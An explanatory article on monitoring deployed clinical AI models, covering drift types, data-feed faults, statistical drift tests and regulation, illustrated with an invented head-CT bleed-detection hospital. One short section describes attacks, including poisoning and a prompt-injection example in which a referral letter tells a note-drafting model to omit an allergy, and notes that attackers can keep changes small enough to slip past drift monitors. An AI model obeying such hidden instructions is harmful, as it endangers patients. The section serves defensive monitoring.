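# Monitoring deployed clinical AI models: metrics for drift, anomalies and attacks

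## What is watched once a clinical model is in use

A clinical AI model is software that takes in data about a patient and returns something a clinician can act on, such as a number, a mark on an image or a draft note. Its developer tests it on past cases before release. Once it is in use, the manufacturer or the hospital monitors it by measuring whether it still performs as it did in those tests. Performance can decline even if nobody has changed the software. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) gives the well-known example of models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They became much less accurate in 2020 because the coronavirus pandemic had filled hospitals with patients unlike those of a few months before.

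Clinical models differ in their inputs and outputs. A risk score uses a patient's record (age, blood pressure, laboratory results) to estimate the probability of an event, such as sepsis within the next few hours. An image reader marks a finding on a scan. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025, and that most of the radiology tools in use lack robust performance monitoring. A language model that drafts notes turns the conversation between doctor and patient into text for the doctor to correct. It is the hardest of the three to assess, partly because there is no single correct note. Its parameters are fixed, but as Price points out, its output can change with the wording of a prompt, earlier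 prompts and any documents that the system retrieves, sometimes within one session.

### One scan, from the scanner to the radiologist

An invented hospital will serve as the example throughout. It runs a model that flags brain bleeds on CT scans of the head.

A doctor in the emergency department orders a head CT for a patient who has fallen. The scanner produces a stack of cross-sectional images and attaches a header with details such as the patient's age, the scanner's make and the slice thickness. A routing program selects the right set of images and sends a copy to the model's server, where another program resizes them and standardises their brightness. The model calculates a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a cut-off, known as the operating point, the system flags the scan and moves it to the top of the radiologist's reading list. The radiologist reads every scan, flagged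 or not, and writes a report. The hospital accepts the diagnosis in that report as correct (the ground truth), though a second scan or an operation may correct it weeks later.

Most of these steps can fail even when the model works correctly. The routing program can pick the wrong images, or the flag can go to a list that nobody opens at night. Price cites an analysis by David Lyell and colleagues of safety reports about such devices. Most of the reports concerned technical problems, but those about how people used the device, or how it fitted into their work, were four times as likely to involve harm to a patient. A hospital that monitors only the model's scores would miss these problems of use and workflow.

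### The accuracy measures

Suppose the hospital scans 100 heads a day and 6 of them show a bleed. Two measures describe how the model sorts them. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the model flags, here 90%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it leaves unflagged, here 95%. An average day then looks like this:

| | Bleed | No bleed | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
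| Flagged | 5.4 | 4.7 | 10.1 |
| Not flagged | 0.6 | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| All scans | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The flag rate, meaning the share of all cases that the model marks as positive, comes from adding the true and the false flags:

$$0.06 \times 0.90 + 0.94 \times 0.05 = 0.054 + 0.047 = 0.101$$

So the model flags about 10% of scans, or about 10 a day. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that truly have the condition:

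$$\frac{0.054}{0.101} \approx 0.53$$

Nearly half the flags are false, even though the model's specificity is 95%, because there are more than fifteen scans without a bleed for every scan with one. Wrongly flagging 5% of the scans without a bleed produces almost as many flags as the bleeds do. The model also misses 0.6 bleeds a day, or about four a week. These errors matter most, and they are hard to count because nobody gives unflagged scans special attention.

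Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the operating point, the cut-off score for flagging a scan. Lowering it catches more bleeds but also raises more false flags. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarises performance across all cut-offs. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity), and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen scan with a bleed scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

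AUROC measures only how well a model ranks scans, so on its own it is a poor way to detect failures. If a software error halved every score, the order of the scans and the AUROC would stay the same, but many bleeds would drop below the old cut-off and go unflagged. Checking calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies, would expose the error. Among scans to which a well-calibrated model gives a risk of 20%, about one in five should turn out to have a bleed. Calibration matters most for risk scores, where a doctor may start treatment once the predicted risk passes a set level.

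### Three kinds of drift

To tell whether a model's performance has changed, a hospital needs a baseline, which is a period or dataset that the hospital has judged acceptable. Drift is a change in the data, relative to the baseline, that persists across many cases.

An expert group hosted by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has classified types of drift fairly carefully. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) compares two blocks of data, $b1$ and $b2$, such as the baseline and the past month. $X$ is the model's inputs and $y$ is the outcome it predicts.

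**Covariate drift** is a change in the distribution of the inputs:

$$P_{b1}(X) \neq P_{b2}(X)$$

In their most telling example, a software update to mammography equipment slightly changed how the images looked. The breast-screening model itself had not changed, but the share of women it would have recalled for further tests tripled. A new scanner with sharper images could have a similar effect at the head-CT hospital.

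**Target drift** is a change in how common the outcome is, or in how staff record it:

$$P_{b1}(y) \neq P_{b2}(y)$$

The pandemic did this to models that predict pneumonia by making pneumonia far more common. Suppose the emergency department starts to scan patients with milder head injuries, and the share of scans with bleeds falls from 6% to 3%. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the head-CT model now produces 2.7 true flags and 4.85 false ones per 100 scans, so its PPV drops from 53% to about 36%. Radiologists would reasonably complain that the model had got worse, even though it distinguishes bleeds from non-bleeds as well as before.

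**Concept drift** is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome:

$$P_{b1}(y \mid X) \neq P_{b2}(y \mid X)$$

Here the correct answer for the same patient data changes. If a new guideline lowers the level of HbA1c (a measure of blood sugar over recent months) at which doctors diagnose diabetes, some patients who counted as healthy now count as diabetic, and a model trained on the old rule is wrong about them. In the head-CT example, the equivalent would be radiologists starting to report tiny bleeds that they used to leave out.

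The group also classes a change in the operating point as concept drift, reasoning that the manufacturer has altered the model's internal definition of truth. This fits poorly with the group's own formula, because a new cut-off changes which scans the system flags but not $P(y \mid X)$. Anyone setting up monitoring would do better to log it as a configuration change, with a date and a name.

The three kinds of drift rarely occur separately. The overall frequency of an outcome is the average of $P(y \mid X)$ over all the inputs, so a new mix of patients usually shifts the frequency too. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccination, which made the disease rarer and weakened the link between infection and death. Sepsis models help to cause their own drift. An alert prompts early treatment, which changes the patient's physiology and the tests that doctors order, so the new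 data no longer resemble the training data.

A fall in accuracy therefore does not identify its cause. The group warns that covariate and target drift can produce the same pattern of decline as concept drift. It regards working out how much each contributes as an open research problem, although it proposes a staged order of checks. Not every drift calls for a new model. A change in the mix of patients may leave ranking and calibration almost intact and still push many more people over the risk level at which doctors treat. The group's criteria for judging how dangerous a drift is are relevant to setting thresholds.

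### Faults, odd cases and attacks

A technical fault is a breakage somewhere along the path from scanner to reading list. For example, an update to the image archive might make the routing program send the images prepared for viewing bone instead of those prepared for viewing brain. This changes the distribution of inputs, so by the formula above it is covariate drift, and a drift metric may well catch it. But the remedy is to repair the feed rather than retrain the model, since training on the wrong images would make matters worse. Faults also tend to start at a definite minute, often when software is released, whereas the effects of an ageing population appear over years. The mammography update is a borderline case because nothing had broken, but the cause was technical and had a date.

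An anomalous case is a single input that differs greatly from the model's development data, while other inputs look normal. Examples include a child's scan given to a model trained on adults and an image streaked by a metal implant. The FDA runs a research programme on such out-of-distribution inputs, and its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* warns that they can lead to unexpected outputs. One odd scan is hardly evidence that the model is failing in general, but it matters a great deal to that patient, and the right response is to tell the radiologist to disregard the score. The anomaly rate is the share of cases that fall outside a limit derived from the baseline. If it rises, the cause is probably drift or a fault.

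An attack is a deliberate act, and none of the MHRA group's three categories was designed for it. Four types recur in the rest of the subject:

- Evasion is altering an input so that the model gives a wrong output, for instance by changing pixels in a scan so slightly that a radiologist would notice nothing.
- Poisoning is corrupting the data from which a developer trains or updates a model.
- Model extraction is copying a model by sending it many queries and learning from the answers.
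- Prompt injection is hiding instructions in text or images that a language model reads as data, such as a line in a referral letter that tells a note-drafting model to leave out an allergy.

Attacks, unlike drift and faults, can be deliberately hidden. An attacker who knows which averages the hospital tracks can keep changes small enough not to shift them, and an extraction attack need not alter any patient's result. Hospitals therefore need other evidence, such as query logs and access records, as well as drift statistics to recognise attacks.

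### Who has to monitor

The manufacturer has the main legal duty to monitor a deployed model. Rotalinti and colleagues describe regulators as enforcing surveillance obligations and carrying out audits. Regulators do not usually monitor models themselves. However, the hospital holds the data, so the maker of the head-CT model cannot calculate its sensitivity at a given hospital unless that hospital shares its radiologists' findings.

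In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to run a post-market surveillance system and gather data on a device's performance throughout its life. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. The provider must follow a monitoring plan, and the organisation that uses the system must monitor it in operation and report serious incidents.

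Those additional duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). High-risk obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The later date applies to medical technologies, and MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* notes that they remain subject to both regimes in parallel. That may change, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a European Commission proposal of December 2025 that would make the device rules the primary framework. For a hospital or manufacturer planning now, the device rules are the better basis,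 since they already apply and look likely to remain whether or not the proposal passes.

In Great Britain, device regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to run post-market surveillance for as long as a device is in service. The UK Information Commissioner's Office also says that an AI system that processes personal data must stay statistically accurate after deployment. Rotalinti and colleagues conclude from this that unmanaged drift can make using a model unfair under data protection law as well as unsafe.

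The United States relies mostly on reports of individual events. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers and importers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they recurred. Clinicians and patients are not required to report. The FDA collects the reports in a public database called MAUDE, and Price gathers evidence that the database works poorly. Of the reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023, 98% concerned five devices, and most described the problem only as a "malfunction". Across all devices, almost a third of reports arrive late.

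Better reporting would not close the gap, because slow decline may never produce an event to report. Suppose the head-CT model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 75%, so that it misses 1.5 bleeds a day instead of 0.6. The radiologists still read every scan and find most of those bleeds, but later than they would have with a flag. Unless somebody traces a patient's injury to a missing flag, the hospital may have nothing it is legally required to report.

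The FDA has one forward-looking instrument, the predetermined change control plan. In its application, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to a model and how it will test them, and may then make those changes without a new submission. The plan covers only updates, but a model can drift without being updated. By early 2026, Price writes, the agency had not authorised any model that adjusts its own parameters in use, so a change in an authorised device's performance comes either from a new version or from a change in the conditions in which it is used.

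The FDA is still consulting on wider monitoring. In September 2025 it requested public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices, including how to detect drift. In August 2026 it released a discussion paper on devices built on generative AI, and some of the paper's 26 questions concern monitoring after release, as Lenz reports in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). According to the agency's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments on the paper closed on 19 October.

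The most concrete step so far is the FDA's contract with ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on health care safety, to help develop a way of evaluating AI-enabled devices in real-world use. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, disclosed the work on 18 November 2026, and ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework, which should measure how devices perform over time where clinicians use them. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, a blog post by a physician (Yesil, 2026), goes further, describing a nationwide surveillance system with 12 months of data, public dashboards and hospital recruitment until March 2027. Schabacker's account is more modest and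 closer to the source. On either account, a hospital already running a model has to choose its own metrics.

Money is part of the reason many hospitals have not set up monitoring. Price observes that insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring infrastructure, so poorer hospitals may be unable to afford it and richer ones have little incentive to build it. Manufacturers do not always supply baseline performance figures either. Of the 903 AI devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024, fewer than one in three came with performance figures by sex, and under a quarter with figures by age. Without figures by age, a hospital that wants to know whether a model has become worse for its older patients must first establish how well it worked for them to begin with.

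## Checking the data that reach the model

A hospital can check a model's input data within minutes, while the correct diagnosis may take days to arrive. It should look for faults in the data first, because they are common, can often be found without statistics, and make every later drift test misleading if they aren't repaired.

### Faults in the data feed

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of monitoring Control Tower, a Mayo Clinic model that estimates which inpatients need palliative care. The model uses 126 variables and runs about 80,000 times a day. Most of its errors came from the infrastructure around it. One database stopped responding every night while it took in new data, and when that process ran late one morning in January 2022, errors appeared in the model's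 scores. In November 2022, a change to the structure of a table of diagnosis codes broke one of the model's queries.

Faults like these usually produce an error message, but a changed code may not. The Mayo team noticed that tests for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, were slowly becoming rarer in the model's data. The clinic had adopted a new laboratory code for the test that the model's software did not recognise. The team linked the new code to the old variable, and the model needed no retraining.

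Faults that raise no error can make a model much less accurate. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of models that predict death in intensive care, lists four such defects that the researchers found in their own software. In one, the software filled in missing values differently in training and in use. That mismatch alone changed the AUROC on an outside dataset by 0.13, roughly the gap between a good model and a mediocre one. Another defect linked two laboratory variables to the wrong source.

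Changes of unit are easier to catch. A creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of 1.0 mg/dL equals 88 µmol/L. If a laboratory switches from mg/dL to µmol/L and the feed carries only the number, a model will treat healthy kidneys as failing, but a simple limit on plausible values would stop the record. Such a limit would miss subtler changes. Li and Plebani (2026) point out in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* that results also depend on the method, the instrument and the batch of reagent. A model may therefore lose accuracy on a new platform even though the test's name and unit stay the same.

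Missing values need to be counted before the software fills them in, because afterwards they look like real data. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* reports that a Danish team found unexpectedly many missing values in key variables when it connected a leukaemia model to live records. Mayo's monitoring software plots the share of missing values for each variable since the model's launch.

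Matching records one by one may be the most useful habit. At the head-CT hospital, the daily total varies by chance between about 80 and 120 scans, so a failure that lost eight scans overnight would not stand out. Comparing the scanner's list with the model's list would reveal the first missing scan. *From Raw Hospital Records to an AI-Ready Surveillance Dataset*, which describes a data pipeline at a Chinese district hospital, recommends checking that as many rows come out as went in, a check that caught two early bugs. It also recommends that software "fail loud", stopping with an error when it meets an unknown heading or value instead of dropping it.

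For that hospital, a basic set of checks might look like this:

| Check | Expected result | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Head CTs scored, as a share of those the scanner completed | 100% within a few minutes | Routing failure or server outage |
| Runtime errors, by type | Close to zero | New software release, expired certificate |
| Headers without age, scanner name or slice thickness | Same share as in the baseline | Changed header format |
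| Type of image series | Brain images every time | Routing program sends bone images |
| Brightness of the air around the head | About −1,000 on the CT scale, where water is 0 | Software skips the conversion to standard units |

The choice of checks is based more on engineering experience than on trials. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources from all industries. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluated it in live use, and 45 included no formal evaluation.

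### Choosing a baseline and a comparison window

Once the feed is sound, the hospital can test whether its patients or images have changed. Every such test compares recent data with a baseline. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write the general rule as

$$\delta(P_{\text{ref}}, P_{\text{cur}}) > \epsilon$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution in the baseline, $P_{\text{cur}}$ is the distribution in the current window, $\delta$ is some measure of the difference between them and $\epsilon$ is the threshold for an alarm. People tend to argue about $\delta$, but a badly chosen $P_{\text{ref}}$ does at least as much damage.

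The training data are the obvious baseline, and the Mayo team used them, but a hospital that buys a model may never see its training data. Live data can also differ from historical data on the first day. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* reports differences in the distributions even after careful mapping of each variable from old records to the live system. Because of such differences, a test that uses training data as the baseline might raise an alarm every week for years.

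A silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but nobody sees its predictions, gives a better baseline. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends running one before launch. The hospital should measure the model's accuracy over those weeks and adopt them as the baseline only if the results are acceptable. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (2026) warns that a monitor may miss a problem that already affects its baseline. If the head-CT hospital had sent bone images to the model from the start, every later week would have matched the baseline.

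The baseline can stay fixed or move forward over time. Suppose the share of patients over 75 is about 30% and rises by half a percentage point a month. Comparing each month with the one before would never reveal the rise, because with 3,000 scans a month, chance alone often moves the share by a point or two. Comparison with a fixed baseline would clearly show the change after a year, when the difference would reach six points. However, if the fixed baseline comes from summer, winter data will always look like drift. Comparing with the same months of the previous year removes most of that seasonal effect.

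The length of the current window is a compromise between speed and sensitivity. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used 14 days, partly because the average hospital stay in their data was just under two weeks. Mayo's dashboard also shows two weeks. At the head-CT hospital, an hour or a day is enough to find a broken feed, a week gives 700 scans for ordinary drift tests, and a month is better for detecting small changes. Drift windows should cover full weeks because weekend head injuries differ from weekday ones.

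### Comparing one variable at a time

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a variable's distribution has moved. Its users divide the variable into bands and compare the share of cases in each. If $q_i$ is the share in band $i$ in the baseline and $p_i$ is the share now, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Each term is positive or zero, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives an equivalent definition, the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences (a standard measure of how one distribution differs from another) from old to new and from new to old.

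Suppose the ages of the head-CT patients change as follows:

| Age band | Baseline | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 40–59 | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| 60–79 | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| 80 and over | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.127 |

The PSI is about 0.13, a minor change by the usual rules of thumb. More than half of it comes from the youngest band, whose share has halved. Each band's contribution is worth keeping beside the total because it shows staff where to look. A band that becomes empty makes the PSI infinite, so analysts merge sparse bands or add a small count to every band.

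How alarming a PSI value is depends on the number of cases and bands. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, who showed that a rescaled PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution when nothing has changed. With a baseline of 9,000 scans and four age bands, a daily PSI would exceed about 0.08 by chance on one day in twenty, whereas a weekly PSI would exceed 0.012 by chance in only one week in twenty. With ten bands, a daily PSI of 0.13 or more would occur by chance on nearly one day in five, so daily values for a variable with many bands are mostly noise at this hospital.

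The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bands. For each value $x$, $F(x)$ is the share of cases at or below it, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new curves:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{cur}}(x)\right|$$

In the age example, half the baseline patients were under 60, compared with 35% now, so $D$ is at least 0.15. With 9,000 baseline scans, the result is significant at the 5% level when $D$ exceeds about 0.14 for a day of 100 scans, or 0.05 for a week of 700. The test suits continuous variables such as age or average brightness, but it is poor at detecting changes at the extremes. If children, who were absent from the model's training data, suddenly made up 2% of patients, $D$ would change by only about 0.02. For categories such as scanner model, the Mayo team used a chi-square test, which compares the observed count in each category with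 the expected one.

### Comparing many variables together

Tests on single variables can miss a change in how variables combine. The head-CT hospital might scan as many old patients and as many trauma patients as before, but more of the trauma patients might be old.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2012, compares whole cases. It needs a kernel, a function $k$ that gives two cases a similarity score, for example close to 1 if they are nearly identical and close to 0 if they are very different. Let $s_{\text{ref}}$ be the average similarity of two random baseline cases, $s_{\text{cur}}$ that of two random new cases, and $s_{\text{mix}}$ that of one case from each group. The formula in *A Kernel Approach to Multivariate Generalized Gammas Convolutions* (2026) then amounts to

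$$\text{MMD}^2 = s_{\text{ref}} + s_{\text{cur}} - 2\,s_{\text{mix}}$$

If the two groups have the same distribution, new cases resemble baseline cases as much as they resemble each other, on average, and the terms cancel. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the baseline, 0.62 within the new data and 0.55 between them, the squared MMD is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12.

An MMD value means little by itself, so analysts shuffle the data to find out what values chance would produce. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, compared 200 baseline chest X-rays with 200 new ones. They then pooled all 400 and, 999 times, split them at random into two groups of 200 and recalculated the MMD. The p-value was $(1+b)/1000$, where $b$ is the number of random splits that gave an MMD at least as large as the original. The method assumes nothing about the shape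 of the data's distribution, but the choice of kernel strongly affects which changes it can detect.

A classifier offers a more intuitive test. An analyst labels every baseline case 0 and every new case 1, trains a model to tell them apart on half the data, and tests it on the other half. If the data have not changed, the model should do no better than chance. With 700 old and 700 new scans, half of them held back for testing, an accuracy above about 53% would be hard to attribute to chance. The classifier also helps staff find out what changed. As *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) explains, the odds it gives that a case is new are proportional to how much more common such cases have become. Staff can look at the scans with the highest odds and may recognise what they share, such as a new head support or a different scanner.

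*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a study of software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays, combined the two ideas by applying a KS test to the probabilities from such a classifier. The test clearly detected a switch to another maker's X-ray equipment (p < 0.001, compared with 0.41 when nothing had changed). A switch to images from the emergency department gave a much weaker signal, with an average p-value of 0.05.

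### Images and the anomaly rate

A CT scan contains millions of pixel values, and no single one means much. Simple summaries are not enough either. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, a study led by FDA researchers, found that average brightness, contrast and texture could not reliably separate chest X-rays from other kinds of medical image. A better method works in five steps:

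1. A neural network converts each scan into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that summarises its appearance. Similar-looking scans get similar lists.
2. Principal component analysis, applied to the baseline embeddings, finds the combinations of those numbers that vary most from scan to scan. The analyst keeps perhaps 20 of these components and discards the rest.
3. Each new scan receives a score $t_j$ on each component, measured from the baseline average. The variance of the baseline scores on that component is $\lambda_j$.
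4. Hotelling's T² adds up the squared scores, each divided by its variance: $T^2 = \sum_j t_j^2/\lambda_j$.
5. The analyst sets a cut-off from a separate set of baseline scans, for example at their 99th percentile. A scan above it counts as an anomaly.

Dividing by the variance puts all the components on the same scale. If a scan lies one standard deviation from the average on one component and three on another, those two components add 1 + 9 = 10 to its T². With 20 components, a typical baseline scan has a T² of around 20, so only values well above that are suspicious. For a single scan, T² is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, one of the measures that Zamzmi and her co-workers used. Their system recognised 98% of CT images taken in the wrong plane and 85% of children's chest X-rays in a stream meant for adults.

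An analyst can also calculate T² for a whole day's scans by applying the formula to the day's average scores and multiplying the result by the number of scans. The daily T² is much more sensitive to small shifts that affect every scan. If a new scanner setting moved every image by half a standard deviation on one component, the T² of a single scan would rise by only 0.25 on average, too little to notice. The daily T² for 100 scans would rise by about 25, which would more than double it.

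The anomaly rate means nothing without an expected value. By construction, a cut-off at the baseline's 99th percentile marks 1% of ordinary scans as anomalies, so the head-CT hospital should expect one a day. Some days will have none (about 37% of them) and some will have several:

| Anomalies among 100 scans | Share of days when nothing has changed |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 63% |
| 3 or more | 8% |
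| 5 or more | 0.34% |

Five anomalies in a day would therefore occur by chance less than once in nine months, so they are worth investigating. A raw count can mislead unless it is compared with the number expected by chance. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, set their cut-off near the 90th percentile and flagged 78 of 898 chest X-rays, about as many as that cut-off would flag in unchanged data.

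The figures in the table depend on an accurate cut-off, and setting one takes a lot of baseline data. With 500 scans, the top 1% is only five scans, and the true rate of anomalies could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. With 9,000 scans, the likely range is 0.8% to 1.2%. Using principal components can also hide some changes. When Badea and his co-workers altered image embeddings only in directions outside the 64 components they had kept, their test raised no alarm in six attempts.

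### Two studies in Canadian hospitals

Two research groups with some members in common have tried these tests retrospectively on patient records from the Toronto area.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays that one hospital system took between 2016 and 2020. Their model looked for 14 findings, and software extracted the correct answers from the radiologists' reports. They used the arrival of COVID-19 as a drift with a known date. They compared samples of 500 images from periods a month apart, using MMD on image embeddings combined with the model's outputs.

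The model's AUROC hardly moved during the first wave of COVID-19, while the drift test detected both the arrival of the disease and the end of the wave, though with a delay. Kore's group concluded that performance figures are a poor substitute for drift detection. That is true, but the stable AUROC may also have been correct. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, and an influx of patients with a new disease need not make the model worse at ranking patients on those findings. Averaging across findings also hid some changes. When a further experiment changed the mix of hospital sites, overall scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings moved more.

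The same study shows how much data these tests need. The researchers simulated drift by adding extra patients of one type to samples of 4,000 images. The test detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% addition of patients over 65, and the researchers could not explain the difference. For men, it needed a 40% addition to reach significance with 4,000 images, and it never did with 500. The head-CT hospital would need 40 days to collect 4,000 scans. Even when a drift test raises no alarm, it may not protect all patient groups equally.

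Subasri and her co-workers tried to detect harmful changes without waiting for outcomes. They used records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Every 24 hours, their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, using 91 variables such as laboratory results. They tried several tests on artificial changes and chose the best combination, MMD applied to the model's outputs instead of its raw inputs. They then applied it to real differences between groups, hospitals and periods.

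The test found no significant shift between the sexes, but it did find shifts by age and for patients who came from nursing homes. It also found one when the group moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, though not in the opposite direction. It detected another when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier years showed no shift because the long window averaged out a short crisis, but the 14-day window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

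The group then used the recorded deaths to check whether the shifts had reduced accuracy, and many had. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. This is the study's most valuable result, because it links alarms from a test that uses no outcomes to real losses of accuracy. It does not show that the test alone can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, since the group needed the recorded deaths to do that.

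Retraining the model whenever the test raised an alarm also worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. However, the paper's reported AUROC gain of 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic is doubtful. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Yet the paper reports values of 0.75 to 0.87 for the main groups of diseases.

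### When drift does not matter

A significant result shows that a difference is probably real, but the difference may be too small to matter. Suppose the ages of head-CT patients have a standard deviation of 20 years. If we compare two weeks of 700 scans each, the average age must differ by about two years to be significant at the 5% level. With 12,300 scans on each side, about four months' worth, an age difference of only half a year is significant. Radiologists would not expect a model to fail because its patients were six months older on average. The same effect appeared in Control Tower, which had 80,000 runs a day. Its average prediction rose over two years with a p-value below 0.001, but Faust's team judged the trend too small to matter in practice.

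Testing many variables adds to the problem. If a hospital tests 126 variables at the 5% level, it should expect about six alarms each time even when nothing has changed. Staff therefore need both the p-value and an effect size, such as the PSI or the standardised difference (the change in the average divided by the standard deviation). A half-year change in age gives a standardised difference of 0.025 however many patients the hospital scans. Mayo's dashboard shows the standardised difference for each variable and how much the variable contributes to the model's predictions, so that staff can look at the important variables first.

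A large change can be harmless if the model doesn't use what changed. In the Toronto study, two hospitals moved to a more sensitive troponin test in 2015, but the mortality model's outputs showed no shift. Badea and his co-workers studied X-ray models whose last layer turns an embedding of 1,024 numbers into a handful of predictions, so most changes to the embedding cancel out. They made six large changes of this kind, and the predictions stayed the same to at least twelve decimal places. A test on the embeddings raised an alarm for all six changes, while a test on the predictions raised none.

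They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. The embedding test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the prediction test in 52%. The size of the embedding change was no better than a simple average at forecasting how much the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) would worsen, while changes in the predicted probabilities forecast it much better. But for AUROC, the embeddings gave the better forecast, so neither test can safely replace measuring accuracy. The two main models were rather weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, though the six-change experiment gave the same result on two better models.

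The opposite failure, in which a model deteriorates but the input tests raise no alarm, is more dangerous. *Validation is not enough*, a long-term study of clinical AI systems, describes models that deteriorated after hospital workflows changed, even though the patients had not changed much. Input tests alone could easily miss that. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, therefore argue that hospitals should test separately for changes in the data and for loss of performance. Labelled cases are expensive, so it makes sense to run the input tests all the time and have experts review a fresh sample of cases when a test raises an alarm.

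That sample has to reflect the new mix of patients. Suppose the head-CT model is wrong on 5% of scans from younger patients and 15% from older ones, and the hospital always audits 80 younger patients and 20 older ones. The audit will show an error rate of 7%. If half of the patients scanned are now older, the true rate rises to 10%, but the audit will still show 7% until somebody changes the sample.

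## Watching outputs before the diagnosis is known

A model's outputs, like its inputs, are available within minutes, and they change only when something happens that the model responds to. Outputs alone can show that the pattern of answers has changed, but not whether an answer is correct. Other models or clinicians can give a second opinion on each case long before anyone knows the final diagnosis.

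### The flag rate

The flag rate takes almost no effort to collect. At the head-CT hospital it should be about 10%, but on a day with 100 scans, chance alone can produce from 4 to 16 flags. The daily figure is therefore useful only for detecting large failures. Over a month of 3,000 scans, the hospital should expect about 303 flags, and usually between 270 and 336. The table shows how several changes would affect that monthly count.

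| What changes | Flag rate | Flags a month | Missed bleeds a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.1% | 303 | 18 |
| Specificity falls from 95% to 90% | 14.8% | 444 | 18 |
| Share of scans with a bleed falls from 6% to 3% | 7.6% | 227 | 9 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 75% | 9.2% | 276 | 45 |
| Sensitivity falls to 70% while the share with a bleed rises to 8% | 10.2% | 306 | 72 |

The flag rate easily detects a surge of false flags or a change in the mix of patients. It would probably miss both falls in sensitivity, the changes that harm patients most. Bleeds are rare, so missing more of them hardly alters the total number of flags, and if bleeds become more common, the extra flags can completely hide the fall in sensitivity.

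The number of scans used to calculate the rate also needs monitoring. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Mayo Clinic radiology team monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it built. For two of them, the number of weekly runs fell to zero. In one case, somebody had changed the description that the scanner attached to a series of images, so the routing software no longer recognised it.

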